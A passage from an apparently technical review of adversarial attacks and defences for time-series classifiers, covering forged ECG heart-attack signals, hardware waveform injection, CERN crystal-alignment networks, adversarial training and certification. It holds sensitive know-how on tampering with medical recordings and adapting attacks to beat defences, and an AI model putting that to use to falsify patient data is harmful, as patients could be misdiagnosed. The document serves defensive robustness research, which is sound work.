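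The preprint's evidence only partly supports its claim that adversarial examples "are not rare". The team added random noise to one altered trace 1,000 times, smoothed the result, and found that the network mislabelled every copy. Across the test set, 87.6% of the altered traces kept their wrong label after noise was added. However, the noise had a standard deviation of 5 before smoothing and only about 1.5 after it, while the attack could move each point by up to 10. The experiment therefore shows that many mislabelled traces lie close to one found by search, but not that random noise would make the network mislabel an original trace.

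### Forging the signs of a heart attack

Jia and Liao look for a universal perturbation, a single change that makes the network misclassify many different recordings, whereas Han's attack computes a new change for each recording. They work with 12-lead ECGs, the standard 12-channel hospital recording, and average the gradient across recordings during the search. At each step, they smooth the gradient over about 50 milliseconds and remove frequencies above 15 Hz. The change can reach 0.1 millivolts (mV) in the limb leads and the first chest lead, and 0.2 mV in the other five. These limits are 10 to 20 times Han's.

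Their comparison method uses the same limits but smooths the perturbation only after computing it.

| Recordings and network | Smoothed afterwards | Smoothed during the search |
|---|---|---|
| PTB-XL, the convolutional network attacked directly | 80.27% | 82.46% |
| PTB-XL, ResNet | 16.60% | 58.09% |
| PTB-XL, convolutional–transformer hybrid | 34.78% | 30.95% |
| CPSC2018, convolutional network | 25.26% | 29.20% |
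| Chapman-Shaoxing, convolutional network | 31.12% | 35.38% |

The gain was large on ResNet but not on the hybrid network, and gains on the other two datasets were about 4 points. Neither column includes a random smooth change of the same size, so it is hard to tell how much of the roughly 30% on those two datasets comes from the search.

In 90.2% of successful attacks, the network classified the recording as myocardial infarction (a heart attack). The researchers attribute this to a forged elevation of the ST segment, the stretch after the main spike, which is a recognised sign of infarction. There is reason to doubt this explanation, because heartbeats fall at different times in different recordings, and one fixed waveform cannot line up with every ST segment unless the recordings are first aligned by heartbeat.

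If the explanation is right, the result means something different from Han's. Jia and Liao designed the change to convince clinicians too. A doctor would also suspect an infarction from a convincing ST elevation, so the network would have read the trace as a doctor would. The problem would be the forged recording, which a better classifier could not be expected to fix.

In their defence experiments, a network trained against PGD kept the same label for 90.2% of recordings under the universal attack. A network trained on both kinds of perturbation matched this figure, with a clean accuracy of 71.2%. Training only on the universal perturbations gave almost no protection against PGD, with 2.98% of labels unchanged. However, a network that ignores a forged ST elevation of 0.2 mV might also ignore a real one. Before using such a network, a hospital should check separately how many real infarctions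 it detects, because overall clean accuracy could hide a drop in detection.

### Who could alter a heart trace

An attacker has to get the change into the recording. Ono, Sugawara and colleagues (2021), in *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals*, consider who might try:

- A patient might hide an arrhythmia to avoid paying for treatment. Patients can handle the device they wear but probably cannot see inside the network.
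- Hospital staff might invent an arrhythmia to charge for unnecessary procedures. They can handle the device and may know how the software prepares and classifies the signal.
- A device manufacturer could build the attack into the hardware.
- An insurer or a pharmacy might profit most, but would need an accomplice with access to the device.

Han and colleagues add people who want to bias a clinical trial, and warn about pacemakers and defibrillators that rely on ECG interpretation.

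Ono's team then tried the attack on hardware, using a signal generator to inject short waveforms into the sensor's readings. An attacker cannot compute a new waveform for each heartbeat in real time or time the injection exactly, so the same waveform has to work on any heartbeat and at any position within it. It also has to pass through the filter that removes drift and mains hum, and be small enough that the software doesn't count it as an extra heartbeat. To make the waveform work at any position, the researchers shifted it at random during the search and maximised the average probability of the target label.

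The waveforms succeeded up to 65.4% of the time during training, but only 3 to 5 times in 40 attempts through the hardware. A success rate of about 10% might be enough to trigger a false alarm on a monitor that runs all day. The waveforms would be a poor way to hide an arrhythmia, because nearly every abnormal beat would have to pass as normal. A patient who wants a normal reading could more easily ask a healthy friend to wear the monitor.

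Digital access removes most of these obstacles. Someone who can edit stored recordings can apply Han's attack exactly as computed, though they might also be able to change the diagnosis directly. Medical Xpress reports that Han's team acknowledged that the attack would be difficult for a hacker to repeat. They recommended authenticating recordings from the sensor onwards so that later software can detect tampering. Authentication would not stop Ono's attack, which alters the signal before the device records it.

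### Whether ordinary noise causes the same errors

Heart traces pick up noise from breathing, muscles, loose electrodes and mains electricity. *Robustness of convolutional neural networks to physiological electrocardiogram noise* describes this noise as an established cause of error for both clinicians and software. Hospitals need to know whether it also causes errors like those Han reported, where the trace still looks clear to a specialist.

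One recent test suggests that ordinary recording noise usually does little to degrade a classifier's performance. *Atrial Fibrillation Detection with Arbitrary Leads via a Codebook-Based Reconstruction-Classification Framework* (2026) adds slow drift, mains hum and muscle noise to clean recordings, at amplitudes from zero up to that of the ECG. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 decibels, where the noise has 0.32 times the amplitude of the ECG, the network's AUROC fell only marginally. For a heartbeat with a 1 mV spike, this means 320 µV of noise, about 30 times Han's limit. The networks and measures differ, but the contrast fits what Ma and Liang found on single heartbeats.

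The 10-decibel level comes from measurements of muscle noise. The researchers had no equivalent figure for drift or hum and used the same level for them, so those tests may be too mild or too harsh. AUROC can also stay high while labels change, if noise shifts all the scores in the same direction and the alarm threshold stays fixed. A hospital should therefore also count changed labels at the threshold it uses.

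Missing channels are another routine fault. Jia, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, report that their 12-lead network withstands electrode noise and masked leads without adversarial training. This is useful evidence about faults on a ward, but little evidence about perturbations found by searching for inputs that cause errors. *Toward Clinically Trustworthy Deep Learning in Cardiology*, a 2026 review, concludes that few cardiovascular studies test their models in adversarial settings or offer guarantees of robustness.

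Noise can also cause errors when it doesn't resemble an adversarial attack. The PhysioNet data has a separate "noise" label, which allows a network to reject a bad recording. A classifier without that label assigns a diagnosis to every recording, even one made after the electrode has fallen off.

### Finding the right angle for a crystal

The concern at CERN is noise rather than tampering. Bent crystals in the Large Hadron Collider steer stray particles away from its heavy-ion beams, but they work only within a small range of angles. Particles they miss can damage the accelerator, add background noise to the detectors or heat a magnet until it stops superconducting.

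An operator finds the right angle by rotating the crystal and recording the signals from two beam-loss monitors. When the crystal starts channeling particles, it traps them, so losses beside it usually fall, and losses at the absorber rise to a sharp peak. A team led by Ricci built a network to recognise this pattern, and Fink and colleagues tested how easily small changes to the signals could make the network misclassify them.

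The network classifies the signals from both monitors in a sliding window. With a window of 500 samples, it would first classify samples 1 to 500, then samples 2 to 501, and so on through the scan. The software z-normalises each channel of the window and adds zeros at the start to bring it to 630 samples. Two convolutional layers, with 256 and 160 filters, process the padded window, and the network averages their output over time to compute the three label scores. The operators see a curve of the channeling probability as the crystal turns and use it to choose a region of the scan. A numerical method then finds the best angle within that region.

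### Noise that affects both monitors

With the budgets of 0.10 for shared noise and 0.02 for each monitor's own noise, the allowed change to channel $c$ at time $t$, in units of that channel's standard deviation in the window, is

$$0.10\,u_t + 0.02\,v_{t,c}, \qquad |u_t| \le 1,\quad |v_{t,c}| \le 1.$$

The shared part $u_t$ is the same for both monitors. If $u_t = 1$ and $v_{t,c}$ is −1 at the crystal and 1 at the absorber, the two readings rise by 0.08 and 0.12 standard deviations. This difference of 0.04 is the largest the perturbation can introduce between the readings. That is a strong restriction, because channeling shows up as the two signals moving in opposite directions. A plain limit of 0.12 on each channel would allow a difference of 0.24.

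Fink and colleagues ran PGD with both kinds of limit on 296 test windows, where the network's clean accuracy was 0.939. They then passed each altered window through the real pipeline to see whether the label still changed. These are the results from Foolbox, one of their two software packages:

| Test | Robust accuracy reported by the attack | After checking in the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Shared and separate noise, with preprocessing | 0.794 | 0.794 |
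| Limit of 0.12 on each channel, with preprocessing | 0.669 | 0.669 |
| Limit of 0.12 on each channel, applied to the network's input | 0.095 | 0.767 |

These figures count a window as robust if the attack failed to change its prediction, even if that prediction was wrong.

PGD changed 61 predictions in the first test and 98 in the second. The 37 extra failures depend on letting the monitors vary independently. If one monitor can drift or develop a fault on its own, 0.669 is a better guide than 0.794.

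The attack in the last row, which ignored the preprocessing, appeared to change 268 of the 296 predictions, but only 69 of those changes worked in the pipeline. The description of the check covers the padding and the limit on each channel but not the link between the channels, so 0.767 is not strictly comparable with 0.794.

### What fine-tuning gained

The team then gave the network further adversarial training, using PGD to alter the windows as training went along. They tested the network before and after this training at three sizes of noise.

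| Shared and separate limits | Before | After | Changed predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise (clean accuracy) | 0.939 | 0.943 | – |
| 0.05 and 0.01 | 0.872 | 0.919 | 38, then 24 |
| 0.10 and 0.02 | 0.794 | 0.862 | 61, then 41 |
| 0.20 and 0.04 | 0.392 | 0.578 | 180, then 125 |

Fine-tuning removed about a third of the failures at each noise level, and the largest gain, 18.6 percentage points, came at the largest noise level. Clean accuracy rose by the equivalent of one window, which is too little to show that fine-tuning improved the network on ordinary data, but there was no measurable loss of accuracy.

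Both the training and the test used PGD, so a different attack might find failures that this one missed. At the middle level, which the team chose as a conservative upper bound on plausible sensor noise, PGD could still change about one prediction in seven. That is too many for a network that runs on its own, and Fink and colleagues conclude that fully autonomous alignment remains challenging.

### Errors that last for several windows

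An operator watching a probability curve might ignore a single odd point, so the team tested whether one disturbance could mislead the network over a longer part of the scan. The change to each sample had to be the same in every window containing that sample, as it would be with a real disturbance.

The researchers chose one recording with all three labels and searched for a single change to it that would lower the channeling probability in windows 190 to 205. Under the usual noise limits, the network's prediction moved smoothly from "channeling" to "partial well" in the targeted region. The rest of the curve kept its shape, so an operator would have seen no sudden jump to suggest a fault.

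Practitioners often wait for several windows to agree before accepting a label. This helps if errors in neighbouring windows are independent, but sliding windows share nearly all their data. With 630-sample windows that advance one sample at a time, the first and last of 16 consecutive windows share 615 samples. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that the label is right. A second scan would be a better check because its random noise would be different.

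The researchers chose a single recording, which shows that lasting errors are possible but not how common they are. They demonstrated only missed channeling and did not try to create a lasting false channeling signal. Proving that no such run of errors exists within the noise limits is a harder problem.

### From a wrong label to harm

Whether a wrong label does any damage depends on who sees it and what they do next.

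| | Heart traces | Crystal alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Network misses the event | A patient with AF goes untreated and may have a stroke | Operators repeat the scan and lose beam time |
| Network reports a false event | A patient has unnecessary tests or treatment | The scan stops early at a poor angle, and the crystal catches fewer stray particles |
| Human check | A doctor in hospital, but perhaps nobody for a wearable device | An expert who can see both signals and the whole curve |

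A doctor who reviews only the alarms from a wearable device can catch false alarms but not missed cases. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the device screens 10,000 people, 100 of whom have AF, and noise flips 2% of otherwise correct labels. The device raises 198 false alarms, all of which the doctor can catch, but it also labels 2 people with AF as normal, and nobody reviews their traces. Han's specialists could still read the altered traces correctly, but this helps only the patients whose traces someone reads. Han and colleagues consider it impractical for clinicians to analyse the volume of recordings that wearables produce.

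Those specialists also saw the traces without the network's diagnosis. A busy doctor who sees "normal rhythm, 100% confidence" above a trace might look less carefully, and the experiment did not test for this.

At CERN, an expert normally watches the scan, and the operators usually align the crystals with low-intensity beams, which limits the immediate danger. A false channeling label does lasting harm only if the numerical optimisation doesn't correct the poor angle and nobody notices it before the accelerator runs at full intensity. This protection would weaken if CERN used the network to automate more of the procedure, as it is considering for future accelerators.

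The chance of harm from one recording can be written as a product:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{wrong label}) \times P(\text{nobody corrects it} \mid \text{wrong label}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{uncorrected}).$$

Neither study estimates any of these three numbers. Robust accuracy can't substitute for the first, because it measures the share of recordings for which an attack found no harmful change, not how often harmful changes occur in practice. Neither study describes a small perturbation that harmed a patient or led operators to misalign a crystal.

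Engineers have little established guidance for filling this gap. Fink, Adiego and colleagues note in *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN* that IEC 61511, the functional safety standard for the process industry, does not consider neural networks in safety systems. A few newer standards address machine learning and recommend that a safety engineer start with a risk analysis, which a control engineer then turns into a concrete requirement for the system.

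For the crystal, such a requirement could limit the error in the final angle instead of the share of changed labels. CERN could test this by adding recorded noise to past scans, running the whole procedure and comparing the resulting angle with the one the experts chose. A hospital could run a new classifier alongside its usual readings, without showing doctors the output. Specialists could then review a random sample of the traces it labels normal as well as those it flags.

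## Training a classifier to withstand perturbations

The fine-tuning that removed about a third of the CERN network's failures is a short form of adversarial training, in which a developer trains a network on series altered to make it misclassify them. Adversarial training is the usual defence for time series classifiers, but it is slow, so developers have also tried adding random noise to the input, averaging several networks and screening for altered series. A defence can look effective only because it interferes with the attack used to test it, so each defence needs a test designed specifically for it.

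### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training looks for the weights $w$ that give the lowest average loss on the training series. Adversarial training looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss after the worst allowed change to each series:

$$\min_w \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\delta_i \in S}\ \ell\big(f(X_i+\delta_i;\,w),\,y_i\big).$$

Here $S$ is the perturbation set, $\ell$ is the loss and $y_i$ is the correct label of series $X_i$. The inner maximum is an attack and the outer minimum is training. Nobody can solve either exactly for a deep network, so the developer alternates between them, one batch of series at a time:

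1. Attack every series in the batch using the current weights, usually with several steps of PGD.
2. Compute the loss on the altered series, using their correct labels. Many developers add the loss on the originals.
3. Update the weights to reduce that loss, then go to the next batch.

In the FGSM example, the four-point classifier had weights (0.5, −0.3, 0.2, 0.4), and the attack, with a budget of 0.1, produced the series (0.10, 0.20, −0.20, 0.00). With a cross-entropy loss and a learning rate of 1, an update on this altered series adds 0.51 times the series to the weights, which become (0.55, −0.20, 0.10, 0.40). An ordinary update would add 0.48 times the original series instead.

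| Weights | Score of the original series | L1 norm of the weights | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.090 | 1.40 | 0.064 |
| After one ordinary update | 0.123 | 1.45 | 0.085 |
| After one adversarial update | 0.121 | 1.25 | 0.097 |
| After two adversarial updates | 0.151 | 1.10 | 0.137 |

Both kinds of update raise the score, but the adversarial update also shrinks the weights that the attack exploits. After two adversarial updates, no perturbation within the budget can change the predicted class of this series.

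The same mechanism can reduce accuracy on unperturbed data. If the small ripple in the earlier coffee example were the only difference between the beans, a network trained with a larger perturbation budget would learn to ignore it, because the attack could always erase it.

### What it costs

Each PGD step needs about as much computation as an ordinary training step. Han trained InceptionTime on both the original series and series altered by 40 steps of PGD, which should take roughly 42 times as long as ordinary training. It actually took 22 times as long for InceptionTime and 38 times as long for ResNet18, a network adapted from image recognition. If Han's times are in seconds, adversarial training of InceptionTime on the UCR archive took about 20 days instead of 22 hours.

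Fine-tuning takes less computation because it starts from a network that already classifies well. Fink and colleagues say it also gave better robust and clean accuracy on the CERN data than adversarial training from scratch, but they publish no figures for this comparison. Training can also concentrate on the series whose predicted class is easiest to change. *Robust AI-ECG for Predicting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (2025) looks for heart traces near the decision boundary, perturbs them, and trains on a mixture of original and altered traces.

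### Why protection may not carry over

Adversarial training only corrects failures that its attack finds within the perturbation set the developer chose. If a timing error shifts a spike of height 3 by one sample, two values in the recording change by 3. That is 30 times an L∞ limit of 0.1, so training within that limit never includes such a change. This is why attacks based on time warping could fool networks trained with PGD.

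Protection can also vary between attacks with the same perturbation limit. Han's adversarially trained InceptionTime gained 12.4 percentage points of robust accuracy under BIM and 10.1 under PGD, but only 4.6 under SWAP.

A classifier withstands an attack much better if it has been trained on that attack. In *CPR*, Jia and Liao (2025) compared defences on 12-lead heart traces under a smooth attack. They measured the F1 score, which combines the share of a classifier's positive calls that are right with the share of true cases it finds. Under attack, an undefended network scored 0.532 and a network trained on that attack scored 0.712, with almost no loss on clean traces. They call the second network an "oracle" because a hospital would not know which attack to expect.

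### Training with an alignment-based distance

One response is to change the distance that defines the perturbation set. RO-TS, an earlier method from Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa (2022), in *Training Robust Deep Models for Time-Series Domain*, replaces point-by-point distance with one that allows for shifts in time. It also replaces the fixed budget with a penalty on large changes:

$$\min_w \max_{a_1,\dots,a_n} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\ell\big(f(X_i+a_i;\,w),\,y_i\big) - \lambda\, D(X_i,\,X_i+a_i)\Big],$$

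where $a_i$ is the change to series $i$, and a larger λ keeps the changes smaller.

Dynamic time warping would be the obvious choice for $D$, but it uses only the cheapest alignment, and the cheapest alignment can switch abruptly as the series changes. RO-TS uses the global alignment kernel, which combines the costs $d_\pi$ of all alignments π:

$$D(X,X') = -\nu \log \sum_{\pi} e^{-d_\pi(X,X')/\nu}.$$

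Suppose there were only two alignments, with total distances 1 and 2. With ν = 1, the formula gives 0.69, so both alignments affect the result. With ν = 0.1, it gives almost exactly 1, the smaller distance, which dynamic time warping would return. The kernel changes smoothly with the input, so an attack can follow its gradient.

Computing the kernel exactly takes time proportional to $T^2$. RO-TS instead samples some alignments at each step and keeps a running average of the results, which takes time proportional to $T$ if the number of samples is fixed. It also stores the current perturbation for every training series and improves it by one step per visit, instead of running a new 40-step attack on each batch. Belkhouja and colleagues prove that this training procedure converges under conditions that deep networks may not meet, but the proof doesn't guarantee any individual prediction.

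Belkhouja and colleagues tested RO-TS on nine datasets with series of 30 to 144 points, using a small network with two convolutional layers. On most datasets, it kept higher accuracy than training on FGSM or PGD examples, under those attacks and under Gaussian noise. Replacing the kernel with Euclidean distance clearly worsened results on three datasets, including ECG5000 and RacketSports, but made little difference on others, including SyntheticControl.

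These tests support the choice of distance only indirectly, because they used FGSM and PGD attacks, which don't shift events in time. A developer worried about clock errors would want results under a warping attack and on a network of InceptionTime's size. The experiments also sampled "15 percent of the total alignments", which needs clarifying before anyone repeats the work. It can't mean all possible alignments, since two series of 61 points have more than 10⁴⁰ of them.

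### Averaging networks trained on different augmentations

Han looked for a cheaper defence than adversarial training and tried five layers that alter each series before InceptionTime classifies it:

- Jitter adds uniform noise between −1 and 1 to about three-quarters of the values.
- RandomZero sets about half the values to zero.
- SegmentZero sets short stretches to zero, up to a quarter of the series in total.
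- Gaussian noise adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.3.
- Smoothing blurs the series with a bell-shaped filter.

The layers stay active when the network is in use. Each layer lowered clean accuracy on the UCR archive from 0.823 to between 0.752 and 0.813. Choosing a layer at random for each pass ("shuffled" in the table) lowered clean accuracy to 0.621. The best results came from training six separate networks, one with each layer and one with none, and averaging their outputs.

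Han also tested defensive distillation, which trains a second network to reproduce the softened probabilities produced by a first. The Carlini–Wagner attack in the table searches for the smallest input change that alters the predicted label.

| InceptionTime, UCR archive | Undefended | Adversarial training | Distillation | Shuffled | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 0.823 | 0.807 | 0.808 | 0.621 | 0.839 |
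| Under FGSM | 0.486 | 0.579 | 0.480 | 0.589 | 0.629 |
| Under BIM | 0.453 | 0.577 | 0.483 | 0.539 | 0.543 |
| Under PGD | 0.437 | 0.538 | 0.457 | 0.543 | 0.559 |
| Under the smooth gradient attack | 0.478 | 0.556 | 0.579 | 0.542 | 0.561 |
| Under SWAP | 0.463 | 0.509 | 0.580 | 0.573 | 0.581 |
| Under Carlini–Wagner | 0.446 | 0.520 | 0.571 | 0.532 | 0.572 |
| Training time, relative to undefended | 1 | 22.0 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 6.5 |

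The average of six has the best clean accuracy and takes 29.4% as long as adversarial training. It scores 3.4 points below adversarial training under BIM and 1.8 points below distillation under the smooth gradient attack. It beats distillation by only 0.1 points each under SWAP and Carlini–Wagner. On ResNet18, which Han tested on a subset of the archive, the average of six did best under all six attacks.

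Han describes BIM and PGD as using the same step size and the same limit, with the random starting point moving each value by at most 0.001. The two attacks were therefore almost identical, yet adversarial training did better by 3.4 points under one and the average did better by 2.1 under the other. Given that difference and the lack of per-dataset results, the InceptionTime figures don't show which defence better withstands small gradient steps. The average has a clearer lead under SWAP and Carlini–Wagner.

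The adversarially trained network may also have been handicapped by training on smaller perturbations than it faced in the test. Han's test attacks moved each value by 0.0005 per step. If the 40 training steps were the same size, training never changed a value by more than about 0.02, a fifth of the test limit. Ten steps of 0.02 would be enough to reach that limit. By the count of PGD steps above, they would also reduce adversarial training time to about 6 times that of the undefended network, slightly less than the average of six takes.

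Individually, the six networks have a mean clean accuracy of 0.783, and combining them by averaging adds 5.6 points. Part of the gain in robustness may also come from combining networks rather than from the augmentations. An average of six plain networks would have been a useful control. Averaging also requires running six networks for every prediction, while an adversarially trained network runs as fast as an undefended one.

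### When a defence misleads the attack

Random layers also make testing harder, because they make the gradient noisy. The 500-point linear classifier from earlier has weights of 0.01 or −0.01 and a margin of 0.3. A RandomZero layer in front of it erases half the values, so the average margin drops to 0.15.

If FGSM computes its gradient from one random draw, the gradient is zero at the 250 points that the layer erased, so the attack changes only the other 250. When the classifier runs again, a new draw erases about half of those changes. The remaining 125 changes of 0.1 lower the margin by 0.125, to 0.025, so on average the label stays the same.

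Now suppose the attack averages the gradient over 20 draws. It then gets a usable value at almost every point and changes all 500. The next draw keeps about 250 of these changes, which lower the margin by 0.25, to −0.10, and flip the label. On average, a change of 0.06 per point is enough to reach the boundary, the same as without the layer, so the layer gave no protection and only looked useful because the other attack was weaker.

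Han's theoretical argument for the random layers assumes that an attack computes its change through one random draw and that the network then classifies the altered series through another, so the change no longer lines up with the gradient. That may be true of the attacks tested, but an attacker who knows about the layers can average over many draws. Han describes no such averaging, so the attacks don't appear to have been adapted to the defence.

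Attacks with many steps already do some of this averaging if the layer draws a new sample at each step. Han's results fit that explanation. Going from one-step FGSM to BIM lowered robust accuracy by 0.2 points for adversarial training and 3.3 points for the undefended network, but by 8.6 points for the average of six. The average's FGSM accuracy of 0.629 therefore probably overstates its robustness. Its BIM accuracy of 0.543 is more credible, but an adapted attack might lower that too.

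A defence can also hide the gradient completely. If a developer rounds every value to the nearest 0.25, a tiny change to the input usually does not change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and FGSM does not change the series. But 0.12 rounds to 0 and 0.13 rounds to 0.25, so a small change can still have a large effect. Testers of such a classifier keep the rounding when computing the prediction but ignore it when computing the gradient.

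Distillation can shrink the loss gradient without moving the decision boundary. Han's version divides all scores by 10 before the softmax during training, which tends to make the second network produce scores about ten times larger. After training, the scores are no longer divided, so the probabilities become extreme and the gradient shrinks greatly, as it did for the rescaled coffee sample.

FGSM, BIM and PGD use only the sign of the gradient, so shrinking the gradient doesn't affect them unless it rounds to zero. An attack that weighs its success against a penalty on the size of the perturbation may barely change the input when the gradient is small. This could explain why distillation did little against the three sign-based attacks on InceptionTime but did well against the other three. However, the pattern didn't recur on ResNet18, where the distilled network scored 0.467 under the smooth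 gradient attack and the undefended one scored 0.491.

Whatever the cause, distillation's better result under the smooth gradient attack is weak evidence of robustness. PGD reduced the distilled InceptionTime's accuracy to 0.457 within the same perturbation limit, so its robust accuracy is at most 0.457.

### Detecting attacks and choosing a tougher model

Instead of changing how a network trains, a developer can look for signs of an attack and pick a network that has withstood similar attacks before. Kocal, Gungor and colleagues (2025), in *ReLATE+*, automate this in three stages:

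1. A detector breaks each series into frequencies with a Fourier transform and into short local waves with a wavelet transform. It flags a series that differs too much from clean training data, and keeps whichever transform flags the larger share of a dataset. Below 13% the dataset counts as clean, above 87% as fully attacked, and in between as partly attacked.
2. If the dataset looks attacked, a second classifier decides which of two families the attack belongs to. One family consists of FGSM, BIM and similar gradient methods. The other contains attacks that search for a minimal change or explore the decision boundary.
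3. The system finds the most similar dataset in a library of earlier results, takes the three networks that did best there under comparable attacks, trains them on the new data and keeps the best.

They tested it on six multi-channel datasets, with 14 network designs and seven attacks. On clean data, the chosen network averaged 93.45% accuracy, compared with 95.00% for the best network on each dataset and 81.00% for a random choice. On fully attacked data, attacks succeeded against the chosen network 1.9 percentage points more often than against the most resistant network and 16.3 points less often than against a random choice. Training three networks instead of 14 reduced computing time by about three-quarters.

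The selection stage picks the most resistant network in the library but doesn't make any network more resistant. On UWave, a set of gesture recordings, attacks still succeeded against the chosen network 42.9% of the time. Adding adversarially trained networks to the library might therefore help more than improving the selection method.

The detector correctly identified 40 of 42 fully attacked datasets. Seven of those 40 were versions of BasicMotions, which it also flagged when clean, so they do not show that it can tell attacked data from clean data. On the other five datasets, it passed the clean version and caught 33 of 35 attacked versions. Two of the five clean versions passed only narrowly, with 12.22% of their series flagged against a threshold of 13%. Kocal and colleagues had chosen that threshold using the same six datasets.

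Smaller changes were much harder to detect. For the four gradient attacks, the wavelet detector's average detection rate fell from over 90% at ε = 0.1 to about 44% at ε = 0.01. The thresholds also apply to whole datasets, so altering one recording in a hundred would hardly change the total.

Kocal and colleagues do not report testing the detector against an attack designed to evade it. An attacker who knew about the detector could search for changes that fool both it and the classifier, as Sokerin's team did with their own discriminator. The ReLATE+ results are therefore evidence that standard attacks leave recognisable traces at ε = 0.1, but not that the detector would catch an informed attacker.

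### Cleaning the input

Purification is meant to remove an adversarial change before the classifier sees the series. A common method uses a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noisy examples into realistic clean ones. The defender adds noise to the input to mask the attack, and the diffusion model then removes the noise. More noise masks more of the attack but also more of the signal. In a heart trace, the model might remove a rare abnormal beat because most of its training traces had none.

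Much of the work on purification concerns images. *TARO* (2026) combines estimates from several noise levels and reports better results than earlier purifiers against image attacks adapted to the defence. *DBLP* (2025) cuts purification time to 0.2 seconds per image. For time series, *INTARG* (2026) describes a diffusion method by Chen and colleagues that cleans recordings of power-system events under real-time constraints, and notes that defences in this field often involve a trade-off between robustness and both accuracy and computation.

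A denoising defence can make a classifier less robust when the attack resembles the signal. In Jia and Liao's comparison on heart traces, a denoising defence called CardioDefense scored 0.384 under the smooth attack, while the undefended network scored 0.532. They explain that a denoiser keeps smooth changes because they look like part of the heartbeat. That would explain why the defence didn't help, but not why it lowered the score by about 15 points.

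The researchers' own method, CPR, uses a mask that marks the waves of each beat to separate heartbeat features from background features. It scored 0.632, the same as randomized smoothing, which averages predictions over many noisy copies of the input. But their proof covers only changes outside the mask, and a smooth attack can alter the beat itself. When they removed the training term that keeps the heartbeat features stable, the score fell to 0.273, so the mask alone doesn't explain the protection.

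### An order of work

The engineer with the pump sensor can start with augmentation, since Han's individual layers added only 6% to 14% to training time. She should base the changes on disturbances she has measured, such as floor vibration, cable spikes and one-sample shifts, instead of erasing half of each window. She should also switch augmentation off when the classifier is in use, so that randomness doesn't interfere with later tests.

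If the network still fails too often under attack, she can fine-tune it on PGD examples. The PGD attack should cover her whole perturbation set, pass through the real normalisation and padding, and take enough steps to reach the edge of the budget. Fine-tuning the CERN network did not measurably reduce its accuracy on clean inputs.

She then needs to retest with an attack adapted to the finished system:

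- If any part is random, average the gradient over many draws, and classify each altered window several times with fresh draws.
- If several networks vote, compute the gradient of their combined output.
- If a step hides the gradient, replace it with a smooth approximation during the search, and add an attack that sees only the outputs.
- If a detector screens the input, require each change to pass it.
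- Include at least one kind of change that the training did not use.

Last, she should recheck clean accuracy for each class. Suppose 950 of her 1,000 test windows are normal and 50 show a worn bearing. Before fine-tuning, the network labels 915 normal and 45 worn-bearing windows correctly, an accuracy of 96.0%. Afterwards it labels 927 and 35 correctly, or 96.2%. Overall accuracy rises, but the network now misses 15 worn-bearing windows instead of 5. She could give these windows more weight in the loss or fine-tune with a smaller perturbation budget, then repeat both the attack and the per-class check.

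## Proving that a prediction cannot change

Suppose every attack in the engineer's retest fails on a window of pump data. The window may be safe, or the attacks may have missed the change that flips its label, as FGSM did when it overshot in the earlier example. Each further failed attack makes it more likely that the window is safe, but never certain. A proof covers every change in the perturbation set, including those nobody tried.

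Belkhouja and Doppa (2022), in *Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features*, distinguish exact methods from conservative ones. An exact method proves either that the prediction is safe or that a harmful change exists, while a conservative method either proves safety or leaves the question open.

Certified accuracy is the share of test series that a classifier labels correctly and for which a proof shows that no perturbation in the allowed set changes the prediction. The true robust accuracy is at least the certified accuracy and at most the accuracy measured under attack. If certified accuracy is 55% and accuracy under attack is 70%, the true figure lies between the two.

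Attacks can also help check the proof, because robustness under attack that falls below certified accuracy could point to a mistake in the certificate. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports that robustness under attack exceeded certified accuracy in every test, by up to 30 percentage points. The comparison is rough, because the attacks had an L∞ limit and the certificate an L2 limit, and the attack figures left out series that the classifier had already mislabelled.

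### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier into one whose predictions come with a certified radius. To classify a 500-point engine recording, it works as follows:

1. Make many copies of the recording, often 1,000, and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every point of each copy.
2. Run the network on each copy and count the labels. The most common label becomes the prediction.
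3. Calculate $p_A$, a lower confidence limit on the probability that a noisy copy gets this label, and $p_B$, an upper limit for the runner-up.
4. If $p_A$ is larger than $p_B$, compute the certified radius. Otherwise, abstain.

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability $p$. For example, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is 1.28 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.1)$ is −1.28. Changing the recording by an L2 size below $R$ cannot alter the majority label.

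Suppose σ is 0.25 and 930 of the 1,000 copies get the label "normal". A standard binomial calculation gives at least 99.9% confidence that the probability of "normal" is 0.9 or more, so $p_A$ is 0.9 and $p_B$ is 0.1. The radius is 0.125 × 2.56, or about 0.32.

The formula comes from the worst classifier that fits these votes. Changing the recording shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, and the majority is lost soonest if the decision boundary is flat and perpendicular to the shift. With 90% of the cloud on one side, such a boundary is 1.28 standard deviations from the centre, which is 0.32 when σ is 0.25. A shift of 0.32 puts the centre on the boundary and ties the vote. For any other boundary consistent with the same votes, the shift needed to lose the majority is at least as large.

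The certificate applies to the majority vote, not to the original network's answer on the clean recording. It has a small chance of being wrong, here 0.1%, because it is based on a sample of votes. It guarantees only that the label stays the same, so a wrong label can have a large certified radius.

An ordinary network often misclassifies noisy copies, which makes the vote inaccurate. According to *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), developers address this by adding Gaussian noise to the training data as well.

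### Why long series are hard to certify

A change with an L2 size of 0.32, the certified radius, moves each point by 0.014 if it is spread evenly over 500 points. A change of 0.1 at every point, the usual limit in attacks on the UCR archive, has an L2 size of 2.24, which is seven times the certified radius.

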